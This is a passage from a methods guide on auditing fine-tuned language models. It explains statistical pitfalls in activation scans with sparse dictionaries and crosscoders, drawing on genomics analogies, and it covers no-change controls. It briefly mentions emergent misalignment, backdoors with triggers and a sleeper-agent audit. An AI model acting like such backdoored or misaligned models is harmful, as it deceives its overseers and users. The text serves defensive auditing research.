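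They also tested the methods where there was no real difference to find, by taking only the untreated blood samples from a study of the immune protein interferon and splitting them at random into two groups. Cell-level methods, which ignore which person a cell came from, reported hundreds of genes as differing between the groups. These methods also produced an excess of false positives across 14 datasets with at least six untreated samples each. The falsely flagged genes were the ones that varied most between individuals. They were also enriched for hundreds of known biological functions, so a biologist could easily have built a plausible story on them. An auditor who reads the passages behind a list of falsely flagged latents runs the same risk of explaining a difference that isn't there.

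As a final check, they compared mice with and without spinal cord injuries and used a separate laboratory technique to test 19 genes that only one of two methods had flagged. The technique confirmed five of the six genes flagged by the method that compared animals, but only three of the 13 flagged by the method that compared cells.

Junttila, Smolander and Elo (2022), in *Benchmarking methods for detecting differential states between conditions*, object that the bulk reference could be biased, because Squair and colleagues defined it with statistical tests designed for bulk data. Pseudobulk methods use the same tests, which may explain some of their agreement with the reference. The random splits and the laboratory check don't have this weakness, and Junttila and colleagues' own comparison of 18 methods also generally favoured aggregation. The methods that ignored the grouping found more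 of the real differences but produced many false positives.

Zimmerman and colleagues had simulated the problem earlier the same year, using genes that did not differ between groups. With five people per group and a threshold of 0.05, a popular cell-level model flagged 56% of the genes when each person contributed 50 cells, and 86% when each contributed 500. With 40 people per group and 500 cells each, it still flagged 89%. This fits the formula for the design effect, which depends on the number of cells per person but not the number of people. Subtracting each person's typical level before testing the cells separately didn't solve the problem either.

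Zimmerman and colleagues recommended a mixed model, which estimates the variation between people and the variation between cells separately. With five people per group, it lowered the false positive rate to about 7%. Averaging each person's cells gave a rate of 2%, below the intended 5%. They considered averaging too conservative because it misses real differences.

Murphy and Skene (2022), in *A balanced measure shows superior performance of pseudobulk methods*, disagreed. They repeated the simulation with some genes that did differ and found that averaging each person's cells performed best. At an equal false-positive rate of 5%, it was the only method to detect more than 90% of those genes. Summing the cells did less well, which they attributed to a missing normalisation step in the simulation. They expected a normalised sum to beat the average but didn't test it.

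In a published reply, Zimmerman, Evans and Langefeld (2022) point out that a mixed model's estimate never varies more than the estimate from aggregation, and that the two vary equally when everyone contributes the same number of cells. They also object that one of Murphy and Skene's measures can give a good score to a test that fails to control false positives. An auditor can largely avoid this dispute by cutting all prompts to the same length, because the sum and the average then differ only by a constant factor and the mixed model loses its main advantage. Neither side defends treating cells as independent. Skinnider (2024), a co-author of the Squair study, writes in *Hiding in plain sight* that aggregation has since increasingly become the norm.

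### Averaging per prompt or per run

To test a claim about two checkpoints, the auditor can average a latent's activation over each prompt's tokens in each checkpoint and subtract one average from the other. This gives 1,000 differences per latent, one for each prompt. An ordinary paired test on these differences accounts for the correlation between tokens in the same prompt. It needs no estimate of ρ and corrects each latent by the right amount, whether the latent is persistent or short-lived.

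For a claim about a recipe, the auditor also averages over all the prompts. Five fine-tuned models then give five numbers per latent, regardless of how many prompts each model is run on. Adding prompts only makes each number more precise.

Prompts can depend on one another too, because researchers often write them from a few templates or paraphrase the same question. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups each prompt with its paraphrases and all the answers sampled from it, and calculates every statistic within these groups first. This reduced one set of 195 test items to 75 independent prompts.

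Some alternatives keep the individual tokens. Clustered standard errors, which Miller recommends for evaluations, add the correlations within each group to the usual formula. The bootstrap in *evalci* (2026), a software library, resamples whole groups instead of single observations. Clustered standard errors need many groups, though. *GYROval* (2026) gives about 50 as the usual minimum and notes that with 11 to 20 groups, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% has an actual rate of 8% to 12%. A scan can easily include 50 prompts but hardly ever includes 50 training runs. Mixed models, another alternative, are slow to fit. The best-performing ones in Squair and colleagues' follow-up tests took an average of 13.5 hours for a single cell type, even on reduced data, while aggregation took minutes.

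A latent can pass a prompt-level test even if its rank depends on which prompts were chosen. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Nasermoghadasi, 2026) compared prompts on which GPT-2, a small model, failed a grammatical task with prompts on which it succeeded. After a strict correction for multiple testing, 146 of 24,576 latents differed between the two groups. The study repeated the analysis five times with newly generated prompts, and the latent with the strongest effect ranked first in only one of the repeats. Ranking first is a harder test than being significant, but audit reports tend to discuss the top-ranked latents.

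### How much fine-tuning runs differ

The most direct evidence comes from Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to call software functions, and repeated each training recipe with different random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices). They ran 500 text passages through every model and recorded which pairs of latents, one from layer 14 and one from layer 22, were active together. Each model's 10,000 strongest pairs served as its fingerprint. The distance between two models is the number of pairs in only one fingerprint, divided by the number in at least one.

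| Training method | Distance between two runs | Distance from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 |
| DPO (learning from pairs of better and worse answers) | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 |
| GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning) | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 |

Two supervised fine-tuning runs were more than half as far from each other as from the original model. For DPO and GRPO, two runs were about as far from each other as from the original model. The DPO and supervised fine-tuning figures are both for 29 training steps. The GRPO runs also differed in length, and one used a different reward, which may have increased the distance between them.

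These distances imply that two supervised runs shared roughly 70% of their changed pairs, and two GRPO runs about half. Sharing half isn't good evidence of a common effect, because any small disturbance will move pairs near the 10,000 cutoff in or out of the set. But it doesn't rule one out. GRPO raised the model's accuracy on 100 held-out tasks from 53% to about 89%, so the training clearly worked. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the GRPO result as a failure to detect a change and don't conclude that nothing changed.

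They also found that rebuilding a fingerprint on a different type of graphics processor could move it by 0.037, as much as changing the seed could. This had distorted some of their earlier results. An auditor should therefore run all the models in a comparison on the same hardware.

The supervised result also held on a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, where reruns were 0.022 to 0.026 apart and about 0.044 from the original. However, the distance summarises thousands of pairs, so it doesn't show how much any individual latent varies between runs. The recipes were also short and narrow. According to Chen and colleagues, earlier studies of what reinforcement learning changes inside models had not compared their findings with run-to-run variation.

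One reason to compare runs by their activations is that comparing weights would greatly exaggerate this variation. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) trained small add-on weights with two seeds. The weight changes had a cosine similarity of only 0.07 to 0.36, but the main direction in which they pushed the model's output agreed at 0.99. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026), weight changes from 15 seeds were nearly unrelated, with a similarity of 0.026, but the models' predictions changed in nearly the same way.

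Studies of emergent misalignment, in which narrow harmful training makes a model misbehave generally, give mixed evidence on whether findings carry over from one training recipe to another. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traced the misbehaviour to attention heads, components that move information between tokens, and found that three of the five most important locations recurred in every fine-tuned model. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found a direction linked to misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, but removing that direction from a copy trained on bad medical advice increased misalignment. A latent that changes in every run on one dataset may therefore not change after training on another dataset with similar effects on behaviour, so the auditor should define the recipe narrowly.

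### The limit set by a small number of runs

Suppose an auditor fine-tunes five copies of a model on the suspect data and five on harmless data, and calculates one average per run for each latent. If the data had no effect on a latent, the labels "suspect" and "harmless" would be arbitrary, and five of the ten runs could be labelled "suspect" in 252 ways. The p-value in a permutation test is the share of these 252 labellings that produce a difference between the two groups at least as large as the observed one.

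In the clearest possible result, all five suspect runs score above all five harmless ones. Of the 252 ways to label five of the ten runs as suspect, only this one and its reverse are that extreme, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. The Bonferroni threshold for 65,536 latents is about 0.0000008, which no effect can reach with only five runs in each group, however large it is.

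Among the 65,336 unchanged latents, about 519 would separate the two groups perfectly by chance. Even if all 200 changed latents also separated the groups perfectly, 72% of the latents that did so would be false discoveries. If the groups are the same size, each needs at least 12 runs before a perfect split can pass the Bonferroni threshold.

A t-test can return smaller p-values because it assumes that the averages follow a normal distribution. To pass the same threshold with five runs against five, the difference between the groups must be nearly nine times the standard deviation between runs. The result depends on the shape of the distribution in its far tails, and ten runs are too few to check that shape. Pooling variance information across latents reduces the required difference but adds further assumptions.

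Comparing several runs with the single original model is even more restrictive. Chen and colleagues prove that if the original behaved like just another run, the probability that it would be further from all k runs than any two of them are from each other could be as high as 1/(k + 1), because any of the k + 1 models could have been the odd one out. With four runs, the p-value therefore cannot fall below 0.2, however large the effect, and reaching 0.05 takes 19 runs. They later trained 20 supervised runs, all of which passed, giving a p-value of at most 1/21. They acknowledge that treating the original as just another run is a modelling choice, since it is the starting point of every run.

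With few runs, it makes sense to test fewer hypotheses. Chen and colleagues compared four supervised runs with four DPO runs on one number, their distance from the original model, and the two sets of distances didn't overlap. This gives a p-value of 1/35, which is respectable for a single test. With five runs of each kind, researchers could also test up to six latents chosen in advance from other data, using a Bonferroni correction.

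A similar limit applies to prompts when a latent rarely fires. If a latent fires on only ten of the 1,000 prompts, the other 990 differences are zero, and a permutation test that swaps the two models' labels prompt by prompt can't give a p-value below 2/1,024. Even a latent that moves in the same direction on every prompt where it fires has to fire on at least 22 prompts to pass the Bonferroni threshold.

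### Working with one model pair

Auditors often get one original model and one fine-tuned model and cannot repeat the training. They can still test whether the two checkpoints differ on a given kind of prompt, and with enough prompts they can do this for all 65,536 latents. When they are deciding whether to approve that particular model, this is the right question to ask. Such an audit can support the claim that latent 4,012 is more active in the new model on medical questions, but not the claim that training on this dataset activates latent 4,012.

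Saved checkpoints from different points in the same run can't replace additional runs, because they share the same starting weights and most of the same random choices. Public models are seldom a substitute either. Tülu 3, an openly documented series built on Llama 3.1, has one checkpoint for each stage of training and two reinforcement learning runs from the same parent. Chen and colleagues calculate that two runs could give a p-value no lower than 1/3, so they use the series only as a consistency check.

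Chen and colleagues advise against borrowing an estimate of run-to-run variation from a different training recipe. In their data, the standard deviations for supervised fine-tuning (0.0014) and GRPO (0.0011) happened to be similar, but they could know that only after measuring both.

For a small model, actually rerunning the training may be practical. Chen and colleagues estimate that the first version of their study used about 35 hours of GPU time, though this may not include the reinforcement learning. For a large commercial model, an auditor might repeat the training recipe on a smaller model and check whether the same kind of change appears each time. The results would be evidence about the recipe at the smaller scale, and applying them to the larger model would require further argument.

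## Errors that come from the dictionary itself

More prompts and more training runs reduce errors that differ from one sample to the next. A dictionary can also introduce an error that is the same on every sample. The difference that an auditor measures for a latent has three parts:

measured difference = true change + dictionary bias + sampling noise

Averaging over more prompts reduces the noise but not the bias. Suppose the dictionary makes 1% of the unchanged latents in the running example, about 650, look 0.05 standard deviations more active in the second model. With 100,000 independent observations per model, each of these latents has an expected test statistic of about 11, far above the Bonferroni cutoff of 4.9, so practically all of them pass. Even if the scan also finds all 200 real changes, about three quarters of the flagged latents are false discoveries. Repeating the scan on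 new prompts would flag the same 650 latents, so the false discoveries would seem to replicate.

Correcting the p-values doesn't help, because a p-value only tests whether chance could explain a difference. These differences didn't come from chance, so their p-values are rightly tiny. A stricter threshold would remove real but weak changes long before it removed the false ones. Requiring a minimum change of 0.1 standard deviations would work in this example, but only because the bias is smaller than that.

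### How a shared latent comes to look chat-only

Minder and colleagues studied this kind of error in crosscoders. Their standard crosscoder has 73,728 latents and describes the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B in its base version (A) and its chat version (B). The errors come from the L1 penalty in the training loss, λ · Σⱼ fⱼ (‖dⱼᴬ‖ + ‖dⱼᴮ‖), which penalizes the lengths of a latent's two directions. It shrinks the base direction of a latent that the base model doesn't use. Researchers had relied on the converse, that a latent whose base direction has zero length must be new in the chat model. Minder and colleagues identify two ways this inference fails.

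They call the first Complete Shrinkage. It affects concepts that are present in both models but weaker in the base model. Suppose that a concept contributes 1.0 to the chat model's activations and 0.3 to the base model's, that the loss uses squared errors, and that the penalty is 0.6 per unit of contribution:

1. Representing the base contribution in full would cost 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 in penalty.
2. Leaving it out costs 0.3² = 0.09 in error, which is less than any partial representation would cost either. Training therefore shrinks the base direction to zero.
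3. The same penalty shrinks the chat contribution only from 1.0 to 0.7.
4. The true contributions would give a score of 0.85 on the 0-to-1 scale, below the 0.9 cutoff for chat-only latents. The learned ones give a score of 1.

The missing 0.3 remains in the base model's activations, but it now counts as reconstruction error.

In Latent Decoupling, the crosscoder rebuilds the concept in the base model, but with different latents. For example, if both models represent a concept in the same way, with directions of length 1 and an activation of 2, a single shared latent adds 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 to the penalty. The crosscoder could instead use one latent with a direction only in the chat model and another with a direction only in the base model. Each adds 2 × 1 = 2, so the total is again 4, and the pair rebuilds the activations equally well. The loss is therefore the same and doesn't favour the shared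 latent. If training ends with the pair, it will appear to the auditor that fine-tuning removed one concept and added another.

Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts. These pairs may reflect a real change in where the chat model uses a concept, but the concept itself isn't new.

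### Measuring how present a latent is in each model

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling. It takes a latent's activations and its chat direction and asks how much of that pattern each model contains. For each latent j, a regression finds the number β that minimises

Σᵢ ‖β · fⱼ(xᵢ) · dⱼᴮ − yᵢ‖²

over many texts xᵢ. The solution is

β = Σᵢ fⱼ(xᵢ) (dⱼᴮ · yᵢ) / (‖dⱼᴮ‖² · Σᵢ fⱼ(xᵢ)²)

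The target yᵢ depends on the problem the auditor is checking for. For each target, the auditor runs the regression once per model and divides the base model's β by the chat model's.

| Ratio | Target yᵢ | Problem it detects | Chat-specific if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error ratio | Activations minus what all the other latents rebuild | Complete Shrinkage | Below 0.2 |
| Reconstruction ratio | The crosscoder's full reconstruction | Latent Decoupling | Below 0.5 |

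In the shrinkage example, β is 0.3/0.7 for the base model and 1.0/0.7 for the chat model, so the error ratio is 0.3 and the latent fails the check. In the decoupling example, the base reconstruction contains the whole concept, so the reconstruction ratio is 1. The cutoff for this ratio is looser because latents overlap in direction, and even a chat-specific latent will match a little of what other latents reconstruct. Both cutoffs allow some presence in the base model, so "chat-specific" means mostly, not completely, absent from the base model.

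Most of the standard crosscoder's 3,176 apparently chat-only latents failed at least one of the two checks. Their reconstruction ratios overlapped heavily with those of shared latents, and some error ratios reached about 0.5. Minder and colleagues calculated the ratios on 50 million tokens, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the failures. They found the same problems in two Llama 3 models and in a smaller Gemma crosscoder that other researchers had trained.

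### What BatchTopK fixes

Minder and colleagues then replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that limits how many latents can be active. For a batch of n texts, it ranks the activations after multiplying each by the summed lengths of the latent's two directions, keeps the n × k largest, and sets the rest to zero. They used k = 100. Because BatchTopK doesn't penalize length, it removes the pressure to shrink a useful base direction to zero. It also discourages decoupling, because splitting a shared concept into two latents uses two of the n × k activations instead of one.

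With BatchTopK, the number of apparently chat-only latents fell from 3,176 to 134, and most of the 134 passed both checks. A method could get this result by missing most real changes, so Minder and colleagues also compared equal numbers of latents from each crosscoder. More of the 3,176 highest-scoring BatchTopK latents passed than of the standard crosscoder's 3,176, whatever cutoff they applied to the ratios.

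The score also became more informative about behaviour. Minder and colleagues added latents to the base model's activations and measured how much this closed the gap between its predictions and the chat model's near the start of an answer. With BatchTopK, the higher-scoring half of the 3,176 latents closed 50% of the gap and the lower-scoring half 6%. With the standard crosscoder, the lower-scoring half did better, so an auditor reading that crosscoder's list from the top would have started with the less important latents.

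BatchTopK has its own bias, towards shared latents. A latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each of the two models has a total benefit of 1.2, so BatchTopK chooses it over one that reduces the error by 1.0 in only one model. Minder and colleagues tried choosing the active latents separately for each model, which produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling. *Delta-Crosscoder* and a paper by Jiralerspong and Bricken propose other designs to make crosscoders more sensitive to differences between the models.

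Crosscoders can also hide differences by wrongly classing latents as shared. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared an ordinary language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its components on each token. A standard crosscoder classed many latents as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. A latent whose two directions have equal length is classed as shared whatever the angle between them, so an auditor should also check the angle.

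### Fitting a dictionary to the difference

An SAE trained on the difference between two models' activations has only one direction per latent, so it can't wrongly shrink one of a pair. Dumas and colleagues also found that, even with a small dictionary of 2,304 latents, a difference-SAE closed 82% of the gap in predictions, against the crosscoder's 60%. Its most chat-specific latents, those with a scaling ratio below 0.3, closed 37% by themselves, while the crosscoder's closed 10% to 20%.

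The difference-SAE is therefore better for finding where two models differ, but it doesn't show which concepts are new, because subtraction discards each concept's starting level. To distinguish a new latent from one that became stronger or more frequent, the auditor has to measure the latent in the base model's activations, for example with Latent Scaling.

### Different seeds give different latents

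Even without these artefacts, a dictionary is only one of many possible descriptions of a model. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the latents in each pair one to one to maximize total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by input weights and matching by direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for the small model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their latents. With nine dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in any one still appeared in none of the others.

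*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) also found that larger dictionaries are less repeatable. The share of latents with a match in a dictionary trained with another seed was 92% for a dictionary of 512 latents, 87% for 4,096 and 54.5% for 32,768, although the largest dictionary also allowed more latents to be active at once.

This rules out scanning by training a separate SAE on each model and reporting the latents that have no counterpart. If 45.5% of latents have no match when an SAE is retrained with a new seed, such a scan with 65,536 latents would report about 29,800 changes between two identical models.

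Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds to measure how stable individual latents are (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*). They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

| How the SAE limits activity | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 81% | 0.3% | 83% |
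| TopK (a fixed number of active latents per token) | 52% | 10% | 89% |
| BatchTopK | 52% | 10% | 89% |

The L1 penalty causes false chat-only latents in crosscoders, but it gives the most repeatable SAEs, while BatchTopK gives some of the least repeatable. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the L1 dictionary reconstructs activations less accurately, and crosscoders may behave differently from SAEs. Still, an auditor who switches to BatchTopK to avoid shrinkage may find different latents in a second training run.

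Longer training doesn't remove the problem, since the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. A latent can also be unstable even when its interpretation is convincing. One of Paulo and Belrose's latents fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An automated test rated that description as accurate, yet the closest latent in the other dictionary did something unrelated.

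Instability doesn't mean that the underlying activity is unreal. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives a simple proof that reconstruction can't identify individual latents. Consider a dictionary without any limit on activity whose directions are the columns of a matrix W, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. It rebuilds activations x as WWᵀx. If Q is any rotation, the dictionary WQ gives

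(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

Dictionaries whose latents differ by a rotation can give identical reconstructions for every input. Limiting the number of active latents usually settles which rotation is best, because describing a concept takes fewer latents when one of them points at it. But this fails when many concepts share a few dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues simulated 80 concepts with directions of their own and 20 that shared a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, too, the unstable latents of different dictionaries covered largely the same region of activation space. An auditor who finds a change in an unstable latent can therefore be more confident that something changed in that region than that the latent describes the change.

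Unstable latents also matter less on average. They fire on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and mostly respond to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Removing them barely affected reconstruction or next-token predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Safety auditors can't ignore them for these reasons, because a latent for a rare trigger phrase might look much the same.

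Researchers have tried to make dictionaries more repeatable. *Aligned Training* (2026) ties each latent's input weights to its direction, which made dictionaries of 65,536 latents for Gemma 2 2B more similar across seeds. The paper also warns that a rival method appeared stable because all its dictionaries were given the same starting weights. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, in which every SAE started from the same seed. Agreement between dictionaries helps confirm a discovery only if they started from different weights.

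### Directions that rotate

Fine-tuning can also rotate a feature, changing the direction in which a model represents a concept. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that current dictionary methods can't distinguish a rotated feature from one that fine-tuning introduced, and that BatchTopK doesn't remove these false positives. They recommend treating features that appear exclusive to one model as hypotheses.

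When training rotates a concept's direction, a crosscoder could in principle describe the concept with one latent, but it may instead use a base-only latent for the old direction and a chat-only latent for the new one. Latent Scaling doesn't reliably catch this, because it searches the base model for the new direction. If the two latents fire together with equal strength and no others interfere, the reconstruction ratio equals the cosine of the angle between the directions. The error ratio is close to zero because the base-only latent already accounts for the concept. A rotation of more than 60° brings the cosine below 0.5, so the old concept passes both checks as chat-specific. The auditor can look for such cases by searching the base model for latents that fire on the same tokens as the chat-only latent, whatever their direction.

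Applying the original model's SAE to both models causes a related error. If a concept's direction rotates by 60°, its projection onto the old direction halves, so the concept seems to weaken even if the model uses it as much as before. Other latents closer to the new direction seem to strengthen. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* reported large changes in latent activations with dictionaries of 16,384, 65,536 and 262,144 latents. Agreement across the three sizes doesn't rule out this error, because Google had trained all three dictionaries on the original model. Dumas and colleagues tried a base-model SAE on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and couldn't interpret the latents that looked chat-specific. They suggest, among other explanations, that the two models may be too different for the method.

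Some researchers treat rotation as the change to look for. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that other developers had trained further to understand images. The researchers took an SAE for the original language model, continued training it on the new model's activations, and measured the angle between each latent's old and new directions. Starting from the old dictionary largely avoids the matching problem, because latent 4,012 in one dictionary corresponds to latent 4,012 in the other. They selected latents that responded to images and whose cosine similarity between old and new directions was in the lowest 25%.

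A quarter of the latents will always be in the lowest quarter, even if the model hasn't changed. The measured rotation also depends on how the dictionary was refitted. When Batra and colleagues refitted on image tokens instead of text tokens, the directions in early layers rotated further, although the language model was the same. Refitting the dictionary on the original model in the same way would show how much rotation comes from refitting alone.

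### Batch effects in genomics

Geneticists call a systematic difference between groups of measurements a batch effect. It can arise when a laboratory processes samples on different days, with different chemicals or on different machines. In 2007, Spielman and colleagues compared gene activity in cells from people of European and Asian descent. According to *A Robust Statistical Method for Association-Based eQTL Analysis*, the data covered 60 European, 41 Chinese and 41 Japanese samples. Of 4,197 genes, 1,097 differed between the two groups after a Šidák correction, which is almost the same as Bonferroni.

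The laboratory had processed most of the European samples earlier than the Asian ones. Akey and colleagues reanalysed the data later that year and, according to *A Genome-Wide Gene Expression Signature of Environmental Geography in Leukocytes*, estimated that at least 94% of genes varied with processing date and ancestry, and 79% with processing date. Because date and ancestry largely coincided, the data could not show how many of the 1,097 differences were biological. The strict correction did not prevent this problem, because the two sets of measurements really did differ.

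A later study, *Transcriptome Sequencing from Diverse Human Populations Reveals Differentiated Regulatory Architecture*, found few genes that differed systematically among seven populations. It had only 45 people, so it may have missed real differences. It also doesn't directly test the original result, because it mostly sampled other populations.

A comparison of two models can have the same flaw. The auditor might run the original model on one type of graphics processor and the fine-tuned model on another, or add chat formatting to the prompts of only one. A less obvious source is a dictionary trained on only one of the models, since the difference in how well it fits them coincides exactly with the difference between the models.

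### Surrogate variables

When batches are unknown, geneticists often use surrogate variable analysis, which Leek and Storey introduced in 2007. It looks for patterns that affect many genes at once and that the variable of interest doesn't explain. *An Efficient Approach to Screening Epigenome-Wide Data* and *Systematic review of genome-wide gene expression studies of bipolar disorder* describe its main steps:

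1. For each gene, estimate the effect of the variable of interest, such as ancestry, and subtract it. The remainders are called residuals.
2. Break the residuals into a few patterns that run across many genes, using singular value decomposition. Shuffle the data to see how strong such patterns would be by chance, and keep only those that are stronger.
3. Find the genes that drive each pattern and use them to calculate a surrogate variable, which has one value for each sample.
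4. Test every gene again, with the surrogate variables included in the regression alongside the variable of interest.

In symbols, if rᵢⱼ is the residual of gene i in sample j, the method approximates it as

rᵢⱼ ≈ λᵢ₁h₁ⱼ + λᵢ₂h₂ⱼ + … + λᵢₖhₖⱼ

where each h is a surrogate variable and each λ is its influence on the gene. *Blind estimation and correction of microarray batch effect* gives the method's main advantage as not needing to know the batches, and warns that it can remove important biological differences.

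In a model comparison, latents take the place of genes. If the samples are prompts, the surrogate variables might capture a prompt's length, language or formatting, and adjusting for these could make the test of each latent more precise. It wouldn't remove a bias that affects every prompt in one model equally. Step 1 subtracts that bias along with the true difference between the models, so the residuals contain no trace of it and the method can't separate the two.

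The samples could instead be fine-tuning runs, say ten on the suspect data and ten on harmless data. Surrogate variables could then pick up technical differences that vary within each group, such as the hardware used for each run. But if the suspect data gives the model a new persona, strongly in some runs and weakly in others, the persona would also appear in the residuals as a pattern across many latents. Adjusting for it could remove the change the auditor is looking for. The method also needs the same latents in every sample, so every run has to use the same dictionary, and the method can't show how much the results depend on the dictionary's seed.

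Preventing the problem during data collection is safer. Geneticists do this by spreading each group of samples across all the batches. An auditor can run both models on the same text, with the same formatting and hardware, and train the dictionary on equal numbers of activations from each. Biases built into the dictionary's training objective, such as shrinkage, will remain because they arise even when the data are balanced.

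## Checking the scan on comparisons with a known answer

Balancing the data doesn't remove the dictionary's own biases, so an auditor still needs to know how often the finished scan is wrong. The auditor can measure this directly by running the scan on pairs of models where the right answer is already known. In a no-change control, the change of interest is absent, so everything the scan reports is a false discovery. A planted-change model is one that researchers have trained to show a new behaviour, so the auditor can check whether the scan misses it.

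### Five no-change controls

The controls in this table run from the one that holds the most fixed to the one that holds the least.

| Control | What it holds fixed | False discoveries it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| A model and its copy | Everything in the model | Differences that come only from processing or dictionary training |
| Two models with shuffled labels | The activations, but not which model each came from | P-values that are too small |
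| Two fine-tunes with different seeds | Training data and settings | Accidents of a training run |
| The original and a harmless fine-tune of matched extent | Settings and amount of training | Changes that any similar fine-tuning causes |
| Networks with randomised weights | Architecture and test prompts | Patterns that don't depend on anything the model learned |

A scan of a model against its copy should find no differences. If it finds any, either the two sides were processed differently or the dictionary produced a difference that isn't in the models. The auditor should run the copy with the hardware and chat formatting planned for the second model, because otherwise the control will miss any differences that these cause.

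To shuffle labels, the auditor tosses a coin for each prompt and swaps the two models' activations if it lands heads. This removes any consistent difference between the models, so a sound test should find almost nothing. All the tokens in a prompt have to be swapped together. In the earlier example with 1,000 prompts, the test that treats tokens as independent would still flag about 8,800 latents after such a shuffle, and the auditor would notice the fault. Shuffling token by token would hide the fault, because it would break up the correlation between tokens in the same prompt.

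Shuffling can't expose dictionary bias, because it removes the bias along with the true differences. In the earlier example, a biased dictionary made 650 latents look more active. The real scan would flag those latents and the shuffled scan would not, just as with real changes.

Comparing two fine-tunes on the same data can expose some of that bias, because the models differ slightly and artefacts such as shrinkage can appear. It also shows how many latents differ between runs by chance. That number may be large, since Chen and colleagues found large differences between repeated runs.

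A model fine-tuned on harmless data shows the effects of training in general, so it is the usual reference for claims about what particular data did. Those effects can be large. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on correct answers with models fine-tuned on incorrect ones. Both were trained with LoRA, a method that trains small add-on weights, and the paper reports that LoRA leaves a substantial signature in the activations whatever the data contain.

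A control can also match the model's training text. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) studies models with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. For each model, the researchers train a control with the same recipe on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with the normal answer. If a method finds the backdoor's target in this control, it is detecting the training text rather than the backdoor.

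*Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in AI-assisted science, argues that a control must go through the whole analysis, including the rules for selecting results. For a crosscoder scan, this means training a new dictionary on the control pair, applying the same cutoffs and giving the latents that pass to the same reader. An auditor who tried four layers and reported the best one should do the same on the control. In Bricken and colleagues' sleeper-agent study, the problem appeared only at the last step of the control, when Claude read the selected latents.

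*Phantom Evidence* measures the strength of a finding by how often the control produces the same finding. Suppose a scan picks out a deception latent from a dictionary of 65,536 latents. If one control scan in four also picks out a deception latent, the probability of finding one by coincidence is one in four, however large the dictionary is.

A control also gives a rough count of false discoveries. If a scan reports 400 latents after the suspect training and 120 after the same amount of harmless training, about 30% of the 400 probably reflect fine-tuning in general. Several control runs are better than one, because the count can vary a lot between runs.

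### Shuffled labels in a cancer study

Li, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Exaggerated false positives by popular differential expression methods*, used shuffled labels to test DESeq2 and edgeR, two of the most popular programs for comparing gene activity. Their main dataset had 109 tumour samples from melanoma patients, 51 taken before treatment with the immunotherapy drug nivolumab and 58 during it. At an FDR of 5%, DESeq2 found 144 genes that differed and edgeR found 319, but only 36 genes were on both lists.

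They then shuffled the "before" and "during" labels 1,000 times and ran both programs on each shuffled dataset. DESeq2 found more genes in the shuffled data than in the real data about 85% of the time, and edgeR about 79% of the time. edgeR had found 319 genes in the real data, and it found 194 of them again in at least half of the shuffles.

Two habits that biologists rely on to spot errors would have made things worse here. One is to trust the genes with the largest differences, but these were the most likely to be flagged in the shuffled data. The other is to check whether the genes make biological sense, but the false ones were enriched for immune functions, which a researcher would hope to see in a study of immunotherapy.

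Li and colleagues traced the problem to the programs' assumption that gene counts follow a negative binomial distribution. The genes that were often flagged in shuffled data fitted this distribution badly, and all of them had outliers. DESeq2 and edgeR also exceeded their target FDR on 12 other large datasets. For large samples, Li and colleagues recommended the Wilcoxon rank-sum test because it uses only the order of the values, so outliers have little influence. Latents pose a similar problem because a typical latent is zero on most tokens and occasionally very active.

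One of two replies published in 2024, *Neglecting the impact of normalization in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulations* (Hejblum, Ba and colleagues), criticised a second experiment by Li and colleagues. In that experiment, Li and colleagues had shuffled only some of the genes and left real differences in the others, so that they could measure power as well as false discoveries. After shuffling, most of the programs normalised the data, adjusting each sample for its total gene count. The unshuffled genes made these totals differ between the two groups, so the adjustment created differences in genes that should have had none. Li and colleagues had run the Wilcoxon test without this step. When Hejblum and colleagues ran it on the same normalised data, it too exceeded its target FDR.

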